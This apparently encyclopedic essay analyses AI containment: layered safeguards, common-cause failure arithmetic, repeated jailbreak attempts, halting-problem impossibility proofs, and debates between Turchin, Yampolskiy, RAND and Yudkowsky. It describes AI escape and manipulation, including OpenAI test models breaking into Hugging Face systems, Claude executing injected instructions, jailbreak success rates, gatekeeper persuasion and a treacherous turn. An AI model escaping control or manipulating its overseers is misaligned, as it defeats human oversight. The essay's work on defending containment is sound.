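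Babcock and colleagues took the idea of layering from computer security, citing guidance from the US National Security Agency. A capable AI might find software flaws that nobody knows about, so they wanted a container that stays secure even if some of its parts are faulty. They proposed nesting the layers so that the system can probe an outer layer only after it has breached the inner ones.

Turchin calculated that if four independent layers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 times. By the same reasoning, he found that thirty much weaker measures, each failing 90 per cent of the time, would all fail together only about 4.2 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

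Turchin also cites the safety record of nuclear reactors. Chernobyl had no concrete containment building, and its emergency generators were off. He concludes that layered safeguards prevented the worst outcomes at plants that had them. But he says reactors have avoided explosions on the scale of a nuclear bomb mainly because their physical design rules them out. The record therefore supports having a sound first layer at least as strongly as having many layers.

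### Coverage and redundancy

A long list of safeguards may provide little backup if each one covers a different channel. A Faraday cage weakens radio signals, while a yes-or-no limit restricts the answers people read. If the cage leaks, the limit on answers does not block the radio signal. The two safeguards provide coverage, because each channel has a barrier, but not redundancy, which requires more than one barrier on the same channel.

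Suppose a box has five channels, each with one barrier that has a 2 per cent chance of leaking. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If operators add a second, independent barrier to every channel, each channel leaks with a chance of only 0.02² = 0.04 per cent. The total falls to

1 − 0.9996⁵ ≈ 0.2 per cent.

The improvement depends on strengthening the barriers on every channel. Doubling the barrier on one of the five would lower the total only from 9.6 to 7.8 per cent. If the operators doubled all five but overlooked a sixth channel with a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the total would be about 10 per cent, no better than the 9.6 per cent calculated for single barriers on the five known channels. Searching for unguarded channels can therefore be more useful than reinforcing guarded ones.

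People should count layers separately for each route out of the box. Babcock and colleagues point out that a system's output can influence its reader without breaching the sandbox or the virtual machine, so those layers offer no protection against it. The researchers considered routes that bypass layers more critical to defend than others because they reduce the container's "effective depth".

Anthropic likewise wants its defences to overlap. It sorts them by whether they apply to the model, the environment it runs in, or the outside content it reads. Training can make a model much less likely to do something harmful, but only a barrier in the environment can make it impossible. In an internal exercise, an employee was tricked into giving Claude harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only barriers in the environment would protect against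 this.

A design can also have independent levels without having independent backups within a level. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling might be separate from its normal controls but have two pumps on the same power cable. Designers need both kinds of independence, according to an IAEA presentation.

### The arithmetic of layers

If *n* layers guard the same route, each fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then all of them fail with probability

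P = *p*ⁿ.

If three layers fail independently, each 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Each further layer with the same failure rate makes that figure ten times smaller.

This result changes greatly if the layers can fail together. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used method across industries. The model assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable every layer, and that the rest are independent. When *p* is small, the chance that all the layers fail is roughly

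P ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Suppose again that *p* is 10 per cent, and that 20 per cent of failures have a common cause. For three layers, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2 per cent. This is 20 times the figure for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of layers.

The common cause may also be the AI system itself. Let *q* be the chance that the system is capable enough to get past all the layers, however many there are. Then

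P = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ.

If *q* is 5 per cent, the total can never fall below 5 per cent. Turchin acknowledges this difficulty, noting that Yudkowsky, in a debate about cryonics, objected to multiplying many small probabilities for separate stages. Turchin suggests that one reason is that a sufficiently capable agent would get through every stage or find a way around them all.

The table compares the three assumptions for layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time.

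| Number of layers | All failures independent | 20 per cent of failures shared | 5 per cent chance that the system is beyond every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

In all three cases, a second layer is a large improvement. After the third, more layers of the same kind add almost no protection unless their failures are independent. With a 20 per cent common-cause share, a team with three layers would gain far more by halving that share than by adding a fourth layer. Halving it would lower the total to about 1.1 per cent.

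Turchin's estimate for 30 weak measures is also sensitive to common causes of failure. If a tenth of each measure's failures came from a cause shared by all 30, the chance that they all fail would rise from 4.2 to about 12 per cent.

Suppose that before any breach, a team thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the system can get past every layer. By Bayes' theorem, this rises to 34 per cent after one layer fails, 84 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three (last column of the table). Each failure is evidence that the remaining layers will fail too, so the team should stop the system at the first breach, as Babcock and colleagues advise, even if two layers are still intact.

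### Where shared causes come from

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause of failure into two elements. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a specification error. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to it, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Engineers can address either. Making each component more reliable reduces both independent and shared failures, while separating the components or using different designs reduces only shared failures.

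Anthropic's Claude Cowork shows how a coupling factor can reduce the number of effective layers. Its virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. The operating system inside the virtual machine enforces four of them, so a program that gained full control of that system could defeat all four. The other two work from outside and would survive, which leaves two layers against that failure. Anthropic designed for this by keeping the inner four simple and relying on the outer two for most of the protection.

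Turchin says that layers are independent if the failure of one does not affect the effectiveness of the others. This condition is weaker than the one his multiplication requires. It rules out what engineers call cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next, but not failures that share a common cause. Two identical locks on a door meet his condition because breaking the first does nothing to the second, yet someone with a key to one can open both.

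He does suggest ways to make shared failures less likely. Layers can act at different stages of an accident and use different mechanisms. A design can also use the accident's own energy to stop it. In most commercial reactors, for example, a runaway chain reaction would quickly deform the core, ending the reaction before a large nuclear explosion could develop.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows how a common cause can defeat the safeguards of a well-engineered plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's equipment held up remarkably well under conditions far worse than its designers had planned for, but the tsunami still overwhelmed the plant. The designers had relied on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working if any one component breaks. That criterion offers little protection when a flood disables many components at once.

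Fukushima was an extreme case, but common-cause failures also matter in routine regulation. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that a higher chance of these failures often accounts for a substantial part of the risk from the deficiencies it assesses.

A realistic value of β for an AI container is hard to estimate. A checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for devices such as valves, based on expert judgement about industrial equipment. The value may be higher for software, because identical copies of a program have identical flaws. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model to digital control systems and stressed that analysts have to identify the software features that could make redundant components fail together.

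Unlike a valve, a hostile AI system would also have reason to look for weaknesses that several layers share. So although 20 per cent is a reasonable figure for illustration, the true one could be much higher. The nuclear industry has exchanged data on common-cause failures since 1994, but AI developers have no comparable record from which to estimate the figure for AI safeguards.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

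One natural way to get independent layers is to have different people build them. In N-version programming, for example, several teams write the same program separately and the computer accepts the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

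Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested extensively.

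The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed in about 700 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes occurred at both universities and were not copies of one another. More than one student, for example, overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. Even the student with the most professional experience of such systems wrote a program with several of the shared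 faults.

Redundancy still greatly reduced failures in the experiment. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 times for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about one failure in a million, so someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk about fortyfold.

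Proponents of the method, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the proponents had not tested for independence in their own experiments. In a later NASA project, four universities produced 20 programs using a development process close to the one the proponents favoured, and the failures were again not independent.

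Knight and Leveson were careful not to overextend their result. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all performed the same task. AI containment is more favourable in some ways. A majority vote fails when two out of three programs are wrong, while a container with three layers still holds if only one works. The layers also usually do different things, so the same mistake is less likely to appear in each.

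The experiment was also too easy a test because its cases were random, so difficult ones came up rarely. An AI system trying to escape would concentrate on the cases that designers find difficult, where separate layers are most likely to fail together.

More testing cannot easily settle whether layers are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion would take billions of trials. They also reject treating independence as an axiom, because the arguments for it are not strong enough.

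AI has made programs cheap to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with writing many programs from one specification, which used to cost too much outside safety-critical industries. The same approach could supply extra layers for a container. But if one model writes all the versions, it is a coupling factor, because its misunderstandings may appear in every version. Using models from different companies would help, though the 27 students had different backgrounds and still made the same mistakes.

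### Many attempts

A safeguard that nearly always works may still fail if a system or an outside attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In Anthropic's prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the risk of a successful attack rose from about 0.1 per cent with one attempt to 5 or 6 per cent with 100.

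The formula would give 9.5 per cent for 100 attempts, so the risk grew more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because the test scenarios differ in difficulty. Early attempts succeed in the easy scenarios, and later attempts are left with those in which the model is hard to redirect.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern at a higher level of risk. In tests reported by VentureBeat, where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the figure after 200 was 78.6 per cent. Extra safeguards reduced it to 57.1 per cent. Restricting the environment protected the model much better than adding those safeguards did. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded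 even without them.

An added layer can look much more effective when researchers count single attempts rather than repeated ones. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier version of the company's screening programs cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The screening therefore stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that would have got past the model's training. But an attacker who made 50 independent attempts, each with a 4.4 per cent chance of success, would still have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

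When a system can try repeatedly, it also matters whether progress carries over from one attempt to the next. Suppose two independent layers each fail on 0.1 per cent of attempts. If the system has to get through both in the same attempt, its chance of escaping in 100 attempts is about 0.01 per cent. If it has 100 attempts to breach the first layer and, once through, can stay there and make 100 attempts on the second, its chance is about 0.9 per cent, roughly 90 times as high.

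This is another reason for the secure reset that Babcock and colleagues require after each test, which removes whatever progress the system has made. It also supports Turchin's proposal to ration use. At his estimated failure rate of 4.2 per cent, the chance of at least one escape reaches about one half after 16 independent attempts. He expects that any containment system would eventually break if millions of AI systems ran for many years.

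### Many alarms, one response

Fences and locks around a nuclear site delay an intruder, and sensors detect one, but guards still have to respond. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that such barriers are not independent layers, because they all depend on the same response. Three fences delay an intruder longer than one does, but the intruder eventually gets over all three if no guard comes.

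Many safeguards for AI can fail from a common cause. A team may install a dozen detectors that work in different ways, but if the same few people answer every alarm, all the detectors depend on those people's judgement.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. An alert on 27 June had led to an investigation, but staff decided not to stop the test. Further alerts followed on 5 and 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation.

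The alarm worked on 27 June, so extra detectors might have made no difference. An independent response would have been more useful, such as a rule that pauses the test automatically or a second team with authority to stop it.

### What extra layers cost

Layers interrupt useful work as well as harmful acts. If each of five independent layers wrongly blocks 1 per cent of safe tasks, about 4.9 per cent of safe tasks will be blocked. Layers can also be expensive. Turchin thinks a container with every known measure might occupy hundreds or even thousands of people for years and cost billions of dollars. He also thinks a new kind of AI could make it obsolete at once. He doubts that anyone in a race to build advanced AI would pay for it, and expects simpler and cheaper systems to become more popular even if they protect less.

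More parts also mean more possible faults. Knight and Leveson note that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable overall. At Chernobyl, for example, the emergency rods meant to shut down the reactor briefly increased the reaction because of how their tips were made, which contributed to the disaster, according to Turchin. The outbound filter that failed at Anthropic was also a safeguard.

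Adding a layer can make total failure more likely. With a 20 per cent common-cause share, a fourth layer lowers the chance of total failure from about 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. If that layer's software had a 0.1 per cent chance of opening a new route out of the box, the chance of total failure would instead rise to about 2.1 per cent. The same flaw would matter much less in a second layer, which lowers that chance by more than seven percentage points.

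Layers can also obstruct one another, as when Claude Cowork's virtual machine shut out companies' security software. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend simple designs partly because complicated ones can contain unnoticed connections between components.

False confidence in layers is harder to measure. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because a vote among the programs would correct the errors. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that companies could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. The assumption that the layers would fail independently thus became a reason to take less care over each one, which would have been a serious mistake when the failures were not independent.

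People may also respond to better protection by taking greater risks. Turchin fears that the owners of an elaborate containment system would run more dangerous experiments, and compares them to cyclists who ride faster because they wear helmets. Researchers dispute whether helmets have that effect, but running more experiments can cancel out the benefit of making each one safer. If new safeguards reduce the chance of disaster from 1 per cent per experiment to 0.1 per cent, and the team then runs 100 experiments instead of 10, the total risk stays at roughly 9.5 per cent.

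Teams sometimes choose to replace one safeguard with another. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter lets its customers supervise less, and it provides a closed environment in which Claude Code can run without asking for approval at each step. Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's requests, so they may lose little without the prompts. But the perimeter then replaces human approval instead of adding a layer to it, and a team that counts both will overestimate its protection.

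Turchin suggests building a practical system from several independent modules that developers can add one at a time. This keeps the initial cost low and lets a team test each module before relying on it. The order matters because a second barrier on a poorly guarded channel usually adds far more protection than a fifth barrier on a well-guarded one.

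## Whether a sufficiently capable system defeats every safeguard

Extra layers do not reduce the chance that a system can get past all of them, which the calculations above set at 5 per cent for illustration. Many writers think the true figure for a superintelligence is close to 100 per cent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) is more cautious, warning that any technology smarter than humans "may be capable of breaking free" of the controls people have designed.

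The argument behind this worry runs roughly as follows:

1. A box is useful only if the system inside can affect people outside, so every useful box has a channel.
2. Designers cannot foresee every way in which a system could do harm through that channel or through a flaw in the box.
3. A sufficiently capable system searches for such ways better than the designers do.
4. A system with harmful goals will use one if it finds it.
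5. Therefore, a sufficiently capable system with harmful goals will defeat any useful box.

A sufficiently capable system defeats every safeguard only if every useful box leaves at least one harmful route open. A child who has memorised the right replies at noughts and crosses will never lose to a superintelligence, because no winning line exists. But in chess, a much stronger player nearly always finds something the weaker one missed. The argument therefore depends on which game an AI's box resembles. Designers do not have to foresee every attack if they can rule out whole classes of attack at once.

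People who say that a superintelligence would defeat every safeguard may mean any of three things:

- Containment fails in principle, because no method could ever guarantee it.
- Containment fails above some level of ability, although it holds weaker systems.
- Containment fails as practised, because developers build poor boxes or none.

A claim about principle requires a proof, a claim about capability levels requires tests of real barriers against real systems, and a claim about practice requires a record of what developers do. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others at all.

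### Speed, leaks and time

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that over a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

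At that ratio, a gatekeeper who takes one minute to read a message gives the system almost two years to plan the next one. But speed only gives the system more time to think. If the gatekeeper sends one reply a day, a fast system receives no more replies than a slow one, and thinking longer cannot supply information about the gatekeeper that is missing from the system's training and inputs. Operators can also run the system on slower hardware. Vinge's argument is strong against a box that allows open-ended conversation, but much weaker against one that releases a few short answers and then resets the system.

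In *The Singularity*, Chalmers argued that a useful box must have a channel, and called a leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". People have to observe a simulated world to get anything from it, and whatever they observe influences them. This means that a useful system must have some influence, but not that every influence is dangerous. In this strict sense, even a "yes" when asked whether a number is prime is a leak.

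In 2012 Yampolskiy advised against ever letting an AI out of its box. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he went further, arguing that no method can fully control advanced AI. He called capability control at best a temporary measure and did not think partial safety was good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concedes that some kinds of control may work in certain situations. Yampolskiy chose to analyse the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

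*Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of his more recent reasoning. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing such control would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of faults for a century or more, with no second chance after a disaster.

The comparison is about permanence, so it does not rule out a temporary box. Suppose a box has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. It has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. Eventual failure is not certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed 2 per cent. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise because AI systems keep improving, so the disagreement is partly about whether safeguards can improve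 faster than the systems they contain.

### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues mathematically that total containment is impossible. The argument builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

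The usual proof supposes that some procedure can correctly predict whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stop" and stopping if it is "run forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

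1. Suppose there is a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always determines correctly whether program R would harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and never harms anyone if T runs forever.
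5. Apply the test to HaltHarm without running it. The result reveals whether T stops:

   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I.

6. T and I could be anything, so the test would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such test exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Under this definition and these assumptions, no algorithm can contain every such system.

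The abstract of an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), describes containment as impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment". The added word matters because the published paper allows for approximate methods, which could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out a single procedure for checking all programs, but engineers only need to reason about the programs they write. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers could also, in principle, design an AI that does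 not run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They thought a system restricted enough to verify would be useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so solving them does not require a system that runs arbitrary programs. CSER's logical argument is stronger. But nobody knows how to design a highly capable AI model so that engineers can verify its behaviour in advance, and CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

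An operator can also refuse to run any program that has not been shown to be safe. The theorem rules out a test that is always right and always reaches a verdict, but it allows one that approves a program only if it finds a proof of harmlessness within an hour. If the definition of harm is right, this test never approves a harmful program, though it rejects many harmless ones. In the extreme case, a test rejects everything. Rejecting harmless programs sacrifices usefulness, which raises Chalmers's dilemma again but does not prove that a box must fail.

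Many safeguards do not test for harm. A room with no network connection, for example, blocks harmless and harmful messages alike.

Other authors have tried to escape or extend the theorem by looking at limited machines. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI architectures that always stop after a finite number of steps. Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it receives no new input, it either stops within that many steps or repeats a state and runs forever. Someone could therefore compute, in principle, whether it stops. But a machine with only 300 bits already has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

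Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an algorithm can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. He proves that no algorithm can do so for all finite systems, or determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system next changes itself. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) adds that checking safety is coNP-complete even when some error is acceptable, so no known method is fast in every case.

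These results also concern general methods and the hardest cases. Gumbau Mezquita's theorems suggest that operators could freeze a system and check it again after each update, because a safety certificate can last if the system has stopped changing. He describes boxing as sacrificing generality, quick verification or an exact guarantee, and his theorems do not rule it out for operators willing to make that sacrifice.

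Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical kind of safety extends to superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable because an ordinary app does not search for ways to cause a disaster. Computability theory does not settle the question, however. The theorem rules out a perfect, universal detector of harm, but it does not show that every useful box fails in principle.

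### Physical limits

Containment might still fail if a system is capable enough. One reply is that physical law limits any intelligence. No system can send a signal faster than light, however clever it is, and it cannot outwit "dumb" precautions such as concrete.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater develop this reply in a RAND report, which they summarise in an essay. They look for limits in computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that a superintelligence called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, add shielding and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

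Greater intelligence does not help a system break a one-time pad. Suppose the message is a single letter, and the key moves it forward in the alphabet by a random number of places from 0 to 25. If the system intercepts a Q, the Q fits all 26 possible messages equally well, so it carries no information about the original letter.

The pad protects only the message, and AIvan might persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, especially if several people must approve an action or each hold part of a secret. Suppose a system must persuade three people who decide independently, each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, and half of those who refuse report the attempt. The system would persuade all three once in 1,000 attempts. If it approached all of them, at least one would report it about 83 per cent of the time. These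 figures would be far too optimistic if the same argument worked equally well on everyone.

Limits from computational complexity are less secure than a one-time pad. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions. A problem can be very hard in general but easy in the cases that come up in practice. The same gap between general and particular cases weakens both the complexity argument for containment and the halting-problem argument against it.

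*Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large returns. A physical limit helps the defenders only if it keeps the system from becoming capable enough to do harm. The speed of light, for example, doesn't protect a missile's target, because a missile can destroy it at a far lower speed.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how far intelligence speeds up discovery when progress depends on experiments. In his model, an agent tests one idea at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and has a chance *r* of finding a productive one. Its overall chance is β + (1 − β)*r*, so a more intelligent agent H progresses faster than a less intelligent agent L by a factor of

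M = (β_H + (1 − β_H)*r*) / (β_L + (1 − β_L)*r*).

Suppose β, the share of unproductive ideas an agent rejects without trying them, is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for another. If one idea in a hundred is productive, the first agent progresses about 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed nine times, however hard the task is.

Luuk then simulated the effect of requiring authorisation at certain steps. In purely digital work, this reduced the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Waiting for approval takes both agents equally long, but it makes up a larger share of the faster agent's time. Slow experiments delayed even an agent that always chose the best idea. It needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

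The ceiling of nine depends on values of β that Luuk chose for illustration. If β were 0.001 for people and 0.9 for a superintelligence, the ceiling would be 900. The model also assumes that intelligence does not speed up the experiments themselves. Luuk's finding about authorisation is more useful because it does not require anyone to know β. Luuk points out that slow experiments give no protection if a means of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier, because the system has nothing to discover and only needs access.

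### RAND's proposal and its critics

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible, and suggest that many safeguards already used against people might be enough. By "reliable" they mean that the safeguards, though imperfect, make each harmful action require more time, computing power or energy and carry a greater risk of detection, so that people can respond.

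Critics object that human attackers have already got past several of the safeguards RAND considers promising, including air gaps. This is a good reason to doubt those safeguards as people have built and used them, but it does not show how well a barrier would work if engineers built it as close to the physical limits as they could. RAND's case is also incomplete, because it shows that limits exist but not that existing safeguards come close to them.

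The critics' objection about scale is stronger. RAND proposes protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence wherever it comes from, which would also help against a stolen or deliberately misused system. But defenders would have to secure every important target instead of boxing one system, and even a small chance of failure at each target would add up. The proposal also calls for repeated security reviews, which could take years that defenders might not have if AI improved quickly.

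RAND treats the question as open. Its *Planning and Preparedness* asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say researchers still have to formalise and test their hypothesis.

*Option control* examines a more pessimistic hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. People would then have to trust one AI to restrain another and would face the same difficulty in verifying the guard. The hypothesis is more plausible for an AI already at large than for one confined to a single isolated machine, since cutting that machine's power does not require superintelligence.

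### A safe level of ability

Turchin accepts that containment fails above some level of capability and proposes staying below it. He thinks an AI with around the ability of ten people working together could be useful and still unable to break out, and he considers anything above 1,000 unsafe. He suggests a very slow oracle as the counterpart to the late-arriving neutrons that let a nuclear reactor run at a steady level. Like a library, it would help people solve problems but could not outsmart them quickly.

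The figure of ten is a guess, based on how many people a boss in a small organisation typically manages. The scale also has to allow for copies, because 1,000 copies of a system as capable as one person might do the work of 1,000 people. No single number can measure the danger, which Turchin says depends on a combination of specific skills such as programming, knowledge of the world, and general problem-solving. A system could be below the threshold in most skills but far above it in finding software flaws.

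Operators can widen the range of capability that is both useful and containable by building barriers that hold more capable systems or by setting simpler tasks that require less capability. For example, Turchin suggests asking a powerful oracle just once, for a narrow program that the operators would then use to search for life-extending drugs. They would still have to check the program, because an untrusted system wrote it and it leaves the box.

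In the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of an ordinary test environment without being superintelligent, which suggests that AI systems are already capable enough to escape such environments. Nobody has measured how capable a system must be to escape a shielded room that releases a few yes-or-no answers, so developers who rely on a capability threshold need to set it well below their best estimate of that level.

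### Usefulness and competition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a box can contain an AI. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI that nobody goes near, under a dozen metres of concrete, is "safe, but useless".

They object to using the AI while it is in the box. Suppose it may talk only to Alice, who wants it to invent new technology. Alice will have to take many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI can in effect act in the world through her. This goes beyond the worry behind the AI-box experiments, because the AI does not need to persuade Alice to release it as long as she follows its instructions.

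Turchin retells an example from the writer Stanisław Lem in which the harm is slow. An AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that this will reduce human fertility and so solve ecological problems. A system can do this kind of harm without leaving its box, and a tripwire set to catch an escape would not go off.

The objection is convincing for inventions that nobody can check, but some useful answers are easy to check. Turchin thinks a very effectively isolated AI could solve only abstract mathematical problems and calls such a system rather useless, but those problems include proving that software is correct, as AI agents did for the xv6 operating system. Yudkowsky and Soares write as if any useful channel gives up safety altogether, but operators can give up less of it by choosing tasks whose answers are easy to check.

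A company with a safe and fairly useful box may still lose to a rival without one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI from a more reckless developer would then control the future. Turchin agrees that effective boxing gives less careful projects an advantage. But the same is true of any precaution that takes time or reduces performance, including work on an AI's goals. It is a reason to reduce these burdens for containment, or to require containment of every developer. Turchin also mentions a proposal to build advanced AI as one international project, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, where a complex box could be useful.

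Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "They won't." Companies connect their AI systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email and photos, because more access makes the products more profitable. Of the three claims about failure, the one about practice has the best evidence. Anthropic ran tests that it believed were offline but that had an internet connection, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. Practice can improve, though. OpenAI has since decided to cut off its frontier models' internet access during training.

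### Containment during testing

Most of the usefulness objection does not apply to tests, because a system does not have to cure a disease or earn money while developers are testing it. It only has to reveal enough for them to decide what to do next, and a list of scores needs a much narrower channel than an invention does. Tests may also be short. If a box has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and the risk is spread evenly, its chance of failing during a month-long test is less than 0.1 per cent.

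Good behaviour in the box does not prove that a system is safe to release, because a treacherous turn remains possible. But developers can still discover dangerous abilities and honest mistakes while the consequences are small.

If an AI system escapes, people may have no good way to deal with it. In a RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer assessed the technical tools for stopping an AI that has spread around the world. Measures against the internet itself would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not work completely, because the network has many alternative routes. Specialised AI programs that hunt the escaped system remain speculative and could get out of control themselves. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. This strengthens the case for containing a system before it can escape, even in an imperfect box.

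Containment can also give researchers time to work on an AI's goals, an approach that Yudkowsky and Soares think could succeed in principle. How much this helps depends on whether researchers use the time for that work and whether a rival releases an uncontained system first. For example, a developer with a six-month lead cannot gain two years by boxing its own system.

Turchin thinks that a project that needs its box has most likely failed already, and gives the box about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile AI. If the box did stop an escape, the developers would learn that the system was hostile, which their earlier tests might never have revealed.
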